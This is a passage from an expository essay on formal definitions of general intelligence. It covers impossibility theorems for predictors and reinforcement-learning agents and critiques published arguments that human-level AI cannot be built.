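A program for the contrarian sequence needs only a copy of the predictor and instructions for outputting the opposite of each prediction. If those instructions take 500 bits, a predictor with a 10,000-bit program fails on some sequence that has a program of at most 10,500 bits. A predictor that can learn every sequence with a program of up to *n* bits must therefore have a program longer than *n* − 500 bits, so no short, elegant program can be a very powerful predictor. Shane Legg published this kind of result in 2006.

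This limited requirement can be met, however. About two million programs have 20 bits or fewer, and a predictor could contain a list of those that keep printing bits forever. It would always predict the next bit using the first program on its list that had not yet been wrong. Every mistake would eliminate at least one program, so it would make at most about two million mistakes on any of these programs' sequences. No general method can compile such lists, since that would mean solving the halting problem, but a correct list exists for every maximum length *n*.

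No program can learn every computable sequence, but some can learn every sequence up to a given complexity. A definition can use this limited requirement to distinguish programs that meet it from those that don't, although someone has to choose the limit and, once again, the machine used to measure program length.

### Two doors

Unlike a predictor, an agent may not get a second chance. If it faces one of the two mirror-image buildings with locking doors and doesn't know which door leads to the reward, it can't try both doors, and it earns nothing by waiting outside.

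| Policy | Score if left is good | Score if right is good |
|---|---|---|
| Go left | 1 | 0 |
| Go right | 0 | 1 |
| Toss a fair coin | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Go left with probability *p* | *p* | 1 − *p* |
| Wait outside forever | 0 | 0 |

Any policy that picks a door on the first turn gets two scores that add up to 1, so it can guarantee at most 0.5. With 100 doors, only one of them good, it could guarantee at most 0.01. Adding a sign that points to a door wouldn't raise the guarantee, because a building where the sign points to the good door and one where it points to a bad door are both computable environments, and a newcomer can't tell them apart.

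We could avoid penalizing agents for unsolvable environments by comparing each score with the best possible score in the same environment. But the best possible score is 1 in both buildings, so every policy falls short by at least 0.5 in one of them. Therefore, no agent can meet a definition that requires it to do nearly as well as possible, from the first turn, in every computable environment.

### An agent that no rival beats everywhere

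The weakest alternative is to require that a policy be *Pareto optimal*, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. If the two buildings were the only environments, every policy in the table would qualify except waiting outside, which does worse than tossing a coin in both.

If the class grows to include all computable environments, the requirement excludes no policy, because Leike and Hutter prove that *every* policy is Pareto optimal over that class. To dominate a given policy, a rival would have to do at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. The two policies must then act differently at some point after identical experiences, and some computable environment leads both to that point and then rewards only the given policy's choice. The rival does worse in this "buddy environment", so it does not dominate. For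 the policy of waiting outside, the buddy environment is a third building, where waiting earns a full reward and opening either door earns nothing.

The buddy environment only has to store a finite history and one action, so it is computable even if the policy is not. It also needs only finitely many states, so restricting the class to such simple environments would not make the requirement possible to meet.

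Hutter proved in 2002 that AIXI is Pareto optimal. This doesn't count in AIXI's favour, because an agent that never does anything is also Pareto optimal. For the same reason, a definition of intelligence can't require the more intelligent agent to do at least as well as the other in every environment. Over all computable environments, such a definition would never rank one agent above another.

### Doing well on average in the long run

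It seems fairer to let an agent make mistakes while it learns and require only that it eventually do as well as possible. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, define two versions of this idea. Both use the gap, on each turn, between the value of the agent's future rewards and the most that any policy could get from the same position. An agent is *strongly asymptotically optimal* if, in every environment, this gap shrinks to zero, and *weakly asymptotically optimal* if the average of the gap over all turns so far does.

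An agent that makes a needless mistake on turns 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on could meet the weak version. It makes only 20 mistakes in the first million turns, so they hardly affect the average. It fails the strong version because the gap reappears before every mistake.

No computable agent can meet even the weak version in every computable environment. The proof adapts Putnam's trick to a trap-free game. The environment runs a copy of the agent's policy and gives a reward of 1 for any action other than the one the policy chooses. The agent earns nothing, though it could have earned 1 on every turn. Choosing actions at random doesn't solve the problem, because the environment can calculate the agent's probabilities and reward the less likely of two actions. The agent can then expect only about half of the available reward.

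Lattimore and Hutter don't think this should worry us much. The hostile environment is roughly as complex as the agent it defeats, and they argue that the world does not generally seem to be adversarial. They make an exception for environments that contain other learners, where each side might gain by becoming more complex than the other.

They also describe an incomputable agent that meets the weak version in all deterministic computable environments if it discounts future rewards by a fixed percentage per turn. The agent has a list of these environments and acts as if the first one that fits its experience were the real one. On turn *n*, it also has a 1/*n* chance of starting a burst of random actions about log *n* turns long. The bursts eventually become long enough to reveal any difference that matters, but they are so rare that the agent explores on only about 100 of its first million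 turns.

This guarantee sets no limit on how long success will take. Suppose a particular sequence of 20 yes-or-no actions would unlock a large reward, but a simpler environment without this reward comes earlier on the agent's list. The agent will treat the simpler environment as real until it enters the sequence by chance. Twenty random actions match the sequence about once in a million tries. Because the agent's bursts of random actions are so rare, the number of turns needed would typically have hundreds of digits. As Lattimore and Hutter acknowledge, in practice we usually care about more immediate behaviour.

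Even the weak version can be impossible for an agent that becomes more far-sighted with age. In their example, an agent at turn 100 cares as much about everything from turn 200 onwards as about the next 100 turns. To find out whether something valuable lies that far ahead, it may have to experiment for as long as it has already lived. If it keeps doing this, the reward it gives up never becomes negligible, and if it stops, it may miss a large reward forever.

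### Doing well on every turn in the long run

Lattimore and Hutter prove that no deterministic policy can be strongly asymptotically optimal in all deterministic computable environments. To illustrate the proof, suppose the discount is 5% per turn and the agent can play *up*, which always earns 0.5, or *down*, which earns nothing. Each time it plays down, it loses 5% of 0.5, or 0.025, from the value of its position. The gap between the agent's value and the optimal value can therefore shrink to zero only if the agent eventually stops playing down.

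A second environment is identical to the first until the agent has played down for the last time. If the agent played down again, it would earn nothing on that turn, but every later down would earn 1. The agent never finds this out, because both environments look the same as long as it plays up. It keeps collecting 0.5 when always playing down would be worth 0.95. Lattimore and Hutter's own version requires a long run of downs to unlock the reward, so that the proof works for every computable method of discounting.

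An agent that acts at random can avoid this problem. Suppose it plays down on turn *t* with probability 1/*t*. The expected loss from exploring shrinks to zero, but the agent never stops exploring for good. The chance that it plays only up from turn 1,000 to turn 1,000,000 is about 0.1%. There is therefore no final down after which the second environment could change without the agent discovering it.

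*A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) uses randomness to construct an agent that meets the strong version, called Inq (for "Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner"). Exploring with probability 1/*t* on turn *t* would not have been enough. If playing down revealed something only on turns 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, an agent that had found nothing by turn 1,000 would have a 99.8% chance of never exploring on any of those turns after that.

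Inq explores more when it expects to learn more. It considers plans of every length, called "expeditions", and is more likely to follow one it expects to change its beliefs about which environment it is in. Its prior leaves only a finite amount to learn, so it gradually explores less. Once it explores little, it can predict the results of any plan over any fixed number of turns.

The two results are compatible because Lattimore and Hutter's theorem covers only deterministic policies. Inq's guarantee also holds with probability 1 rather than in every possible run, and it requires that the agent not keep becoming more far-sighted. Cohen and colleagues suspect, but have not proved, that the strong version is impossible for agents that keep becoming more far-sighted.

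With a fixed discount per turn, the results for deterministic computable environments are as follows:

| Agent | Weak version | Strong version |
|---|---|---|
| Computable, with or without randomness | Impossible | Impossible |
| Incomputable and deterministic | Possible | Impossible |
| Incomputable and random | Possible | Possible |

Inq is incomputable, so Cohen and colleagues tested an approximation of it in small simulated grids with a single source of reward. In a 20-by-20 grid, the approximation did better than Thompson sampling, which Leike proved to be weakly asymptotically optimal, and did about as well as another exploring agent. In a 10-by-10 grid, all three performed about equally well.

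### Optimal inside a trap

Both versions of asymptotic optimality compare the agent with the best policy *from its current position*. An agent that has gone through the wrong door will never earn anything again, but neither would any other policy in its place, so the gap is zero. That agent is therefore strongly asymptotically optimal in the two buildings, while one that waits outside is not, because it could still do better.

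Cohen and colleagues give the example of an agent that destroys itself on its first turn and receives no reward from then on, whatever it does, and it too counts as optimal. An agent can't satisfy the definition just by looking for traps, since it also has to learn to do well in environments without any. But the definition doesn't penalise it for falling into one. Lattimore and Hutter consider this unavoidable when learning in environments where some mistakes are permanent.

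### The danger of trying everything

Cohen, Catt and Hutter, who invented Inq, later proved in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) that a strongly asymptotically optimal agent will, with probability 1, end up either "destroyed" or "incapacitated". They assume that no course of action in the real environment brings almost the maximum reward forever.

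Suppose the agent has tried some dangerous action nine times and never tries it again. Some computable environment matches its experience so far but gives the maximum reward forever after a tenth attempt. The agent would miss that reward, so it would not be optimal in that environment, as it must be in every computable one. It must therefore make a tenth attempt and, by the same reasoning, an eleventh. As long as the opportunity keeps coming up, it has to try the action infinitely often.

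If each attempt has a 1% chance of destroying the agent, the probability that it survives 100 attempts is 37%, and the probability that it survives 1,000 is less than 0.005%. The agent can avoid eventual destruction only if the opportunity disappears. The theorem applies to any event, so it doesn't depend on how destruction is defined. Either the event happens, or the agent permanently loses any recognisable opportunity to cause it with more than negligible probability. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation because an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose much of its ability to act before it could no longer destroy itself.

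Weakly asymptotically optimal agents have nearly the same problem. They end up destroyed unless opportunities for destruction become rare enough to make up a vanishing share of their turns. Thompson sampling and Inq try everything in this way, even in environments where the assumption about maximum reward is false.

Laurent Orseau proved in 2010 that AIXI is not even weakly asymptotically optimal, because it can stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a simplified agent that has two actions and a discount of 10% per turn. One action always gives a reward of 0.5. The other may start to give 1 from some unknown turn onwards, or it may never give anything. If the agent tries the second action on turn 100 and gets nothing, the probability that it will ever give a reward falls to about 1%. Another attempt would mean losing 0.05 in reward, so the agent stops trying the action.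 It therefore never discovers the higher reward if the action starts to give it on turn 200.

This is a failure by the standard of asymptotic optimality, but Cohen and colleagues think it is reasonable behaviour in a dangerous world. One of them recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. It bothered him that he could never find out, but he sensibly didn't try. His caution would be a failure under a definition of intelligence that required asymptotic optimality in every computable environment.

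### Narrower guarantees

One response is to narrow the class of environments. In *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal*, Sunehag and Hutter (2012) show that agents that assume the best can be asymptotically optimal in any finite class. With 1,000 deterministic environments, for example, such an agent acts as if it were in the most rewarding environment that still fits its experience. Each time it observes something that doesn't fit, it eliminates at least one environment, so this can happen at most 999 times. The agent can still fall into a trap while it is learning.

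Much research on reinforcement learning, in which agents learn from rewards, excludes traps by assuming that an agent can get from any situation to any other. Requiring eventual success can then distinguish good learners from poor ones, because an agent can recover from any mistake and traps can't explain its failure. But Cohen and colleagues warn that methods which rely on this assumption may fail catastrophically where it is false, as it is for any machine that can break.

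Cohen and colleagues' own proposal keeps the full range of computable environments and weakens the guarantee. Their agent, Mentee, explores only by letting a mentor choose its next action. They prove that Mentee eventually performs at least as well as the mentor, and that the probability that it asks for help falls to zero. This works only if the mentor can be trusted not to do anything disastrous, but the mentor doesn't have to be an expert. In a simple test environment with traps, Mentee did better than both its weak mentor and the asymptotically optimal agents.

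## Do impossibility proofs show that human-level AI cannot be built?

Putnam's contrarian sequence defeats a predictor by running a copy of it and doing the opposite of what the copy predicts. Several writers have used this trick, or similar theorems, to argue that no machine can match a human being. To succeed, they have to show that every machine fails at something people can do, because a definition of general intelligence that excludes people is useless for comparing them with machines.

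### Gödel's theorem and the human mathematician

A formal system is a set of axioms and rules of proof that a computer program can apply. In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel showed how to take any such system that includes basic arithmetic and construct a sentence that is true exactly when the system cannot prove it. If the system is consistent, meaning it never proves a contradiction, it cannot prove this sentence, so the sentence is true.

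The Oxford philosopher John Lucas argued in *Minds, Machines and Gödel* (1961) that Gödel's incompleteness theorem shows a difference between people and machines. He reasoned that a machine that proves theorems works like a formal system, so there is a sentence it can't prove, but a human mathematician can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that the sentence is true. The physicist Roger Penrose developed the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and concluded that human understanding depends on physical processes that no computer can simulate.

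But to see that the sentence is true, the mathematician has to know that the system is consistent, and that can be hard to know. Gottlob Frege spent years working out a set of axioms for arithmetic, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in them. A contradictory system can prove anything, including its own Gödel sentence, which is therefore false. A mathematician who trusted Frege's axioms and concluded that their Gödel sentence was true would have been wrong. She can prove only that the sentence is true if the system is consistent, and Putnam pointed out in 1960 that the system can prove this too.

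People do no better with such a sentence about themselves. The philosopher C. H. Whiteley replied to Lucas with a sentence to the effect that Lucas cannot consistently assert it. Lucas would contradict himself by asserting it, while everyone else can assert it consistently, but nobody would conclude from this that Lucas lacks a mind. In *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) describe a similar core objection to Lucas and Penrose, that people can't be certain their own reasoning is sound either.

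Turing answered a version of this argument, which he called "the mathematical objection", in 1950. He agreed that any given machine will answer some questions wrongly or never answer them. But he argued that critics had asserted without proof that "no such limitations apply to the human intellect". He added that people often give wrong answers too, and that outdoing one machine on a question does not mean outdoing all machines, because another might answer it correctly. In a 1947 lecture he had said that "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent". He said the theorems do not limit the intelligence of a machine that makes no claim to be infallible.

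### Learning to behave like a person

*Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) argues that learning from data would take an astronomical amount of time and data to produce a program that behaves as people do. The paper accepts that human thought may be a form of computation, in which case such a program exists.

They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who works under ideal conditions. She can draw examples from a distribution *D*, each of which pairs a situation with something a person did in it. The data contain no errors and no sampling bias, and she can use any machine-learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. Van Rooij and colleagues call her task *AI-by-Learning*. Given a limit *K* on the size of the program and a way of sampling from *D*, she has to find a program of length at most *K* for an algorithm *A* that,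 with probability at least *δ*(*n*), satisfies

P(*A*(*s*) ∈ *B*ₛ) ≥ |*B*ₛ|/|*B*| + *ε*(*n*), for a situation *s* drawn from *D*.

Here *n* is the number of bits needed to describe a situation, *B* is the set of all possible behaviours, and *B*ₛ is the set of behaviours that people might show in situation *s*. The fraction |*B*ₛ|/|*B*| is the chance that a behaviour picked at random from *B* is in *B*ₛ. The margin *ε*(*n*) and the probability *δ*(*n*) only have to be "non-negligible", meaning at least 1/*n*ᵈ for some fixed *d* once *n* is large.

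The pass mark is very low. Suppose there are 16 possible behaviours and people might show two of them in each situation. A random choice is then human-like 12.5% of the time. If *n* is 100 and both functions are 1/*n*², Dr. Ingenia's program needs to be human-like only 12.51% of the time, and she may fail to find such a program in 9,999 attempts out of 10,000. Van Rooij and colleagues chose easy conditions to make their result a lower bound on the difficulty of the real problem.

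The criterion, however, is similarity to people rather than skill. A machine could fail it by solving problems in ways no person would, even if it solved them better than people do, just as the aeroplanes failed in French's story about seagulls. So even a flawless proof would apply only to *human-like* AI, and extending it to every machine of *human-level* ability would require a further argument.

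### The reduction from Perfect-vs-Chance

To show that AI-by-Learning is intractable, van Rooij and colleagues show that anyone who could solve it quickly could also quickly solve a different problem, *Perfect-vs-Chance*, that is known to be hard. In that problem we receive samples that each consist of a string *x* of *n* bits and a single bit *y*. We also get a size limit *k* and a promise that one of two things is true:

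- An efficient program of size at most *k* predicts *y* from *x* every time.
- No program of size at most *k*, however slow, predicts *y* correctly with a probability of more than 1/2 + 1/2^(*n*^(1−*c*)), where *c* is a constant between 0 and 1.

We have to work out which case holds. If *n* is 10,000 and *c* is 0.5, the second case allows an advantage over coin tossing of only 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or less than 10⁻³⁰. Even with such a large gap between the cases, telling them apart can be hard because we don't get to see the perfect program, even if it exists. Good encryption, for example, produces output that looks like random noise to anyone without the key, although a short program containing the key can reproduce it exactly. Van Rooij and colleagues rely on a 2022 proof by the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara that Perfect-vs-Chance is intractable, by which they mean NP-hard.

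Now suppose that somebody had a quick method for AI-by-Learning. We could use it on Perfect-vs-Chance as follows:

1. Treat each string *x* as a "situation" and each bit *y* as the "behaviour" in it, and set *K* equal to *k*.
2. Run the learning method many times to get many candidate programs.
3. Test every candidate on new samples and keep the most accurate.
4. Answer "perfect" if it is noticeably better than chance, and "chance" if it isn't.

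If a perfect program exists, the learning method must have a probability of at least *δ*(*n*) of finding a program that beats chance. If that probability is only 1 in 10,000, the chance of never succeeding in 100,000 runs is less than 1 in 20,000. In the other case, no program of the permitted size is noticeably better than chance, so no candidate can be. Ten billion test samples per candidate would be more than enough to tell a real margin of 1 in 10,000 from luck. For *n* = 10,000, that is *n*^2.5 samples, so the testing still counts as quick.

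A quick method for AI-by-Learning could therefore be used to solve an NP-hard problem quickly. Most specialists believe no method can do that, even one that uses randomness, as this one would. Van Rooij and colleagues call their conclusion the Ingenia Theorem.

### What van Rooij and colleagues conclude

Van Rooij and colleagues do not say that human-like AI is impossible in principle. They say that nobody can claim it is inevitable, because such a claim requires a practical procedure that is bound to find it, and according to their theorem, no such procedure exists. They consider it "astronomically unlikely" that any system built in the next few decades or so will be anything like a human mind. They say systems built in that time will be "decoys", which look human-like but are wrong in exponentially many situations.

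They extend this to language, reasoning, perception and other broad capacities, since each of these also has to handle an unlimited range of situations. Engineers also cannot avoid the theorem by building a mind in pieces. If they could model every piece quickly and combine the pieces quickly, they could model the whole quickly, which the theorem rules out.

Van Rooij and colleagues argue that current systems can look impressive because people test them too gently. They cite studies in which systems stopped seeming human-like under stricter tests, and they infer that anyone who finds an AI very human-like has not tested it critically enough. Some tests are certainly too gentle, but if every success is taken to show that the test was too easy, no result can count against applying the theorem to real systems.

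The theorem's low pass mark makes this awkward, because language models routinely do far better than a random choice from the dictionary, as when they complete "thank you very" with "much". Van Rooij and colleagues nevertheless say that existing systems fail to meet even this standard. The best defence of their claim is that the formal requirement concerns situations of ever greater length, so success at everyday lengths doesn't meet it. But then the theorem doesn't establish the length, *n* bits, at which learning becomes impractical. If the computation required grew in proportion to 2^(*n*/1,000,000), the growth would be exponential, but a length of ten million bits would multiply the requirement by only 1,024.

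### Is human behaviour one of the hard cases?

The reduction feeds the samples in Perfect-vs-Chance to the learning method, even though they need not come from people. It therefore works only if the method can learn from *any* source of examples that a program can generate quickly. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, identifies this as the central flaw. Van Rooij and colleagues introduce AI-by-Learning with *D* as the distribution of human behaviour, but the full proof in their appendix requires the method to work "regardless of the distribution".

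If *D* is human behaviour, the proof does not show that a method for learning it would also solve Perfect-vs-Chance. A method might learn how people behave and still be useless at breaking codes. If *D* can be anything, the proof is valid, but the problem no longer has any special connection with AI or people. The proof then shows that no quick method can learn every function that a quick program computes. Guerzhoy notes that computer scientists have known this since the 1980s.

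To test the argument, Guerzhoy replaces human behaviour with ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The mathematics stays the same, because the proof assumes nothing about *D* except that a program can sample from it quickly. The same reasoning would therefore imply that no machine can feasibly learn to classify these photographs, but neural networks learned to do so in 2012.

A defender could object that ImageNet is a fixed collection, whereas the theorem concerns what happens as situations become more complex. This objection does not apply to Guerzhoy's other example, in which a machine has to learn whether the average brightness of an image, on a scale from 0 to 255, is below 128. A short program can do this for images of any size by averaging the pixels, and a machine can learn the task from examples. Yet if we replace "situation" with "image" and "behaviour" with "dark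 or light", the proof applies just as well to this task as to human behaviour.

Guerzhoy compares the mistake to calling a particular logic puzzle intractable because puzzles of that type are NP-hard in general. Some of those puzzles have a structure that makes them easy to solve. Similarly, Cook's team solved one large case of the travelling salesman problem, which is also NP-hard in general.

This also undermines the claim to have found a lower bound. Van Rooij and colleagues made Dr. Ingenia's task easier by giving her perfect data and a low pass mark, but harder by requiring a method that works on every distribution. Nobody knows whether the resulting task is easier or harder than the real one.

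### Can the proof be repaired?

Guerzhoy sees several barriers to repairing the proof. One is that it would need a mathematical definition of human-like behaviour. Human behaviour is highly structured (people who play chess mostly follow the rules, for example), and the proof would have to use facts about that structure. A formula in which *B*ₛ stands for "whatever people might do" contains no such facts.

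Perhaps human behaviour includes the hard cases because people can carry out any algorithm. Van Rooij and colleagues think that people can in principle compute any computable function with pen and paper, though their proof doesn't assume it. Guerzhoy doubts that this is enough. Working memory is small, so people write down their intermediate steps, and seeing those steps may make a learner's task much easier. If the data leave them out, the task may become impossible for uninteresting reasons. For example, nobody can learn to predict what a person will write when encoding messages with a secret random key. But a machine doesn't need to guess a stranger's key to behave like a person, since other people can't guess it either.

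The remaining barrier is *inductive bias*, the tendency of a learning method to favour some patterns over others. A method can do very well on data that contain the patterns it favours. Convolutional networks, for example, learn easily from photographs because they are designed to look for the same local features everywhere in an image. Similarly, children learn to talk from a tiny sample of what people say, presumably because their brains favour the kinds of pattern that languages contain. A child could not learn an arbitrary distribution from Perfect-vs-Chance either, so if general intelligence required this ability, people would not be generally intelligent.

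Guerzhoy does not claim to have shown that machines can learn human behaviour. Perhaps nobody will ever find a suitable inductive bias, and he agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that there is no proof that AGI is inevitable.

Guerzhoy discusses the possible defence that *D* is not completely arbitrary, because a program must be able to sample from it quickly. He says that the 2024 paper and a post by van Rooij on the social network X both imply that this restriction matters. But the restriction excludes very little, because a program can quickly generate strings that no person would ever produce, or the outputs of a cryptographic function that nobody can reverse.

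Van Rooij and Guest returned to the subject in *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence* (2026), where they treat the theorem as established and say that the sun will die before anyone creates AGI through machine learning. They also argue that because engineers build every existing system within hours, months or years, none can have the general abilities that people have. This second argument assumes the point in dispute, that human behaviour is one of the distributions that take too long to learn, and they offer no new argument for it.

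Another of their arguments doesn't need the theorem. People used tide tables to predict high and low water long before they knew what caused the tides, and nobody would say that the tables explain the tides, as Radboud University reports in its account of the article. Likewise, a machine could behave exactly like a person without explaining how people think. But this is only an objection to using AI systems as theories of the mind, because a tide table can predict the tides accurately without explaining them.

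### Safe, trusted and general

Panigrahy and Sharan return to Gödel's method, but they don't try to separate people from all machines. They argue that an AI system can have at most two of three properties, which they define as follows:

- A system is *safe* if it never makes a false claim. For every instance of a task, it either answers correctly or abstains, for example by answering "don't know".
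- A system is *trusted* if people assume that it is safe.
- A system is an *AGI* if, whenever a human has a provably correct solution to an instance of a task, the system can also solve that instance with some probability above zero.

One of Panigrahy and Sharan's tasks is to determine whether a program always halts. In the simplest version of their proof, the AI system, *A*, is deterministic and always finishes. They write a program *G* that runs *A* on the question of whether *G* always halts. *G* then loops forever if *A* answers yes, and halts if *A* gives any other answer.

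If *A* answered that *G* always halts, the answer would be false, so a safe system can't give it. *G* therefore halts. Anyone who trusts *A* can use these steps as a short proof that *G* halts, but *A* can't give that answer, so by the definition it is not an AGI.

A longer version of the proof covers systems that act at random or might never finish. In this version, *G* takes a written record of *A*'s computation as part of its input and checks the record instead of running *A*. Retraining *A* to recognise *G* as a special case wouldn't help for long, because Panigrahy and Sharan could write a new *G* for the retrained system.

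The proof is sound, but it gives people an advantage that has little to do with being human. It lets them assume that *A* is safe, while *A* can't use that assumption to answer the question about *G* without making the assumption false. A second AI system that assumed *A* was safe could also conclude that *G* halts. Similarly, we could build a machine that asks an expert, Alice, whether it will ever stop, then runs forever if she says it will and stops otherwise. If Alice never makes false claims, she can't say that it will stop, although everyone who trusts her can work out that it will. Panigrahy and Sharan say they are not arguing that human reasoning is strictly superior.

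Panigrahy and Sharan's definition of AGI covers every instance that *any* human can provably solve, so a system has to match all human experts combined, which no individual could reliably do. They accept that a reader may prefer to call this superintelligence. But the definition is also far too easy to meet, because it asks only for a probability above zero of answering correctly. A program that tosses a coin and answers "always halts" or "doesn't always halt" has a 50% chance of being right about any given program, so it counts as an AGI for this task. It isn't safe, because it can make mistakes, and all the difficulty comes from the requirement never to make one, as Turing said in 1947.

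### Time limits and small errors

Arguments that rely on Rice's theorem can fail under a fixed time budget, but a result by Panigrahy and Sharan still holds under one. They write a program that queries *A* on whether the program itself will still be running after *T* steps. If *A* outputs yes, the program stops at once, and otherwise it loops forever.

Suppose *T* is a trillion. If *A* answered after a million steps that the program would still be running at step *T*, the program would stop long before then and *A* would be wrong. A safe system must therefore either work for almost a trillion steps or answer "don't know". But somebody who trusts *A* can prove in a few lines that the program will still be running. The same construction works for whether a route exists between two points in a very large network, if a program describes the network.

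Allowing *A* to be slightly unreliable doesn't remove the problem either. Panigrahy and Sharan consider a system that always finishes and whose probabilities are roughly right. For example, if it answers "halts" with a probability of 70%, the program must halt with a probability between 45% and 95%. For any such system, some program provably halts with a probability of at least 99%, but the system always abstains on it.

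These are worst-case results about programs written to make one particular system fail, and Panigrahy and Sharan say that the system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems. They speculate that self-referential questions may become less artificial as AI systems become more general. In a later version, they retitled the paper *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, replacing "safe" with "accurate" and "AGI" with "human-level reasoning". The new title makes it clearer that the theorems concern mistakes in reasoning, not harm in the everyday sense.

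*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* also concerns certification. It argues that a checker could verify a general system at one fixed moment, but that no algorithm can extend that verification to cover changes the system later makes to itself. Even if that is right, somebody could still build the system, though without a permanent guarantee that it was safe.

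### The infinite choice barrier

Schlereth makes the broadest claim. *The Infinite Choice Barrier* (2025), an announcement posted under the name mmschlereth, calls AGI "not just hard but provably impossible" and lists three theorems, on "semantic closure", the "non-computability of frame innovation" and the breakdown of statistics in open-ended situations. A post with the same title on the forum LessWrong defines AGI as an algorithmic system "capable of performing all cognitive tasks at or above human-level performance".

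The mathematical setup in that post uses a different standard from the definition, which required only human-level performance. It takes a computable policy *π* that answers every problem *x* with *π*(*x*), and measures how far this is from the *optimal* answer, *Φ*(*x*). If the problems include all halting questions, every computable policy must get some of them wrong, as Turing proved, but people can't answer every halting question either. To apply this result to human-level AI, Schlereth would have to show that people find the optimal answer where every algorithm fails, which Lucas and Penrose tried to establish.

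The idea of "frame innovation" has a similar weakness. The announcement uses the move from Newton's physics to Einstein's as an analogy. Even if no algorithm could make such a leap, almost no human has made one either, and we don't usually say that people who haven't revolutionised physics lack general intelligence. A definition that required such a leap would be a definition of rare genius.

*AGI Is Mathematically Impossible (3)*, by a writer using the name ICBTheory, makes a further argument based on Kolmogorov complexity and claims that most real-world problems are "fundamentally incompressible". That is true of random data. For example, if the right answer to a problem is a record of 1,000 unseen coin tosses, neither a program nor a person can do better than guess. But the problems people solve have enough structure for a brain of limited size to find and use, and the argument would have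 to show that no program can use the same structure.

The general objection to Schlereth's argument is that a general intelligence can get some questions wrong. Everyone does, and most of us would still say that people are generally intelligent. A proof that every algorithm fails at something therefore does not rule out an algorithm that fails less often than any person.

### What the proofs establish

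Once we write out what each argument requires of a general intelligence, it becomes easier to see what it proves.

| Argument | What a general intelligence must do | Would people qualify? | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lucas and Penrose | Recognise that its own Gödel sentence is true | Only if they knew their own reasoning was consistent | A consistent formal system with basic arithmetic cannot prove some true sentences |
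| van Rooij and colleagues | Learn quickly from any distribution that a program can sample quickly | No | If NP-hard problems have no quick solution, no quick method can learn everything |
| Panigrahy and Sharan | Solve everything any human can provably solve, and never make a false claim | No | A system that never errs must abstain on some questions that people who trust it can answer |
| Schlereth | Give the optimal answer to every problem | No | At most, every algorithm sometimes gives a worse answer than the best possible one |

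None of these results shows that a machine cannot do what people do. A proof of that would have to describe something people do reliably, then show that no program can do it with a realistic amount of time, memory and data. The hard part is describing a human ability with enough mathematical precision to reason about it. Lucas and Penrose named such an ability but could not show that people have it. Van Rooij and colleagues started from behaviour that people do show, but their proof does not use any facts about that behaviour.

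## Does measuring against human performance remove the problem?

A test can use people's performance on the tasks instead of a mathematical description of human abilities. Any task a person has done is possible, so a definition limited to such tasks seems unable to demand the impossible. This is partly why human-relative definitions, which base the tasks or the pass mark on what humans can do, are popular. But such a definition must specify which humans to use and how to treat abilities that no human has.

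### Tasks that somebody has done

A definition of general intelligence that counts only tasks humans can do excludes the halting problem, because nobody can determine for every possible program whether it will halt. It also excludes settling Goldbach's conjecture until somebody proves or disproves it. The set of tasks therefore grows as people solve new problems. Proving Fermat's Last Theorem joined the set in 1994, when Andrew Wiles completed a proof that mathematicians had sought for more than 350 years.

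One person's success doesn't guarantee that anyone else could do the same task, because some tasks depend on private information. An essay in The Hinternet gives the example of a couple who speak their own version of a language. If AGI is defined as a system that can perform any intellectual task a human can, the definition, read literally, requires an AGI to understand every such private language.

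The essay concedes that defenders of AGI mean a system that could *learn* any such task. A linguist who has never heard Karakalpak, a Turkic language spoken mainly in Uzbekistan, can work out its grammar and learn to speak it. A machine might do the same, but only if it had as much contact with speakers as the linguist. A test that compares machines with humans therefore has to give both the same information and resources, as well as the same tasks.

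### Which humans?

Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, observes that "better than the average human" leaves open which humans, which tasks and what conditions. The choice of humans alone can reverse the verdict. "Any task a human can do" might mean what a typical adult can do, what specialists can do in their own fields, or what anyone at all has done. Suppose four candidates take two exams, with these invented scores:

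| Candidate | Medicine | Law | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical adult | 20 | 25 | 22.5 |
| Doctor | 90 | 25 | 57.5 |
| Lawyer | 20 | 90 | 55 |
| Machine | 70 | 70 | 70 |

The machine beats the typical adult on both exams, and its average is higher than the doctor's or the lawyer's. It still fails a definition that requires matching a specialist in every field, but so do the doctor and the lawyer. If the standard is all humans together, the machine has to match the best score anyone has ever achieved on each exam.

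Aguilera Briones examined the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Evidence from 2024 and 2025 supported the claim under definitions based on task performance, but not under those based on psychological tests or efficient learning. It was inconclusive under economic definitions without evidence that machines were replacing workers. Aguilera Briones did all the scoring alone and says the method still needs independent testing.

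In *On the Differences between Human and Machine Intelligence*, Yampolskiy (2021) argues that no individual meets the standard of all humans together, because each person can learn only a small share of the fields people have mastered and we can't combine different people's skills in one person. He concludes that humans are not general intelligences. He uses "human-level AI" for a machine restricted to human abilities and "AGI" for an agent that can learn anything another agent can learn, which he considers the same as superintelligence.

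By Wang's standards, a definition that excludes normal humans defines something other than intelligence. A further problem with Yampolskiy's own definition is that no program can meet it. An agent that could learn whatever any other agent can would have to learn every computable sequence of bits, since each sequence has some program that predicts it perfectly. Putnam proved that no single program can learn them all. Yampolskiy limits AGI to abilities that an agent can learn efficiently, but this doesn't help much, because producing a sequence that contradicts a predictor at every bit takes little more computation than running the predictor once per bit.

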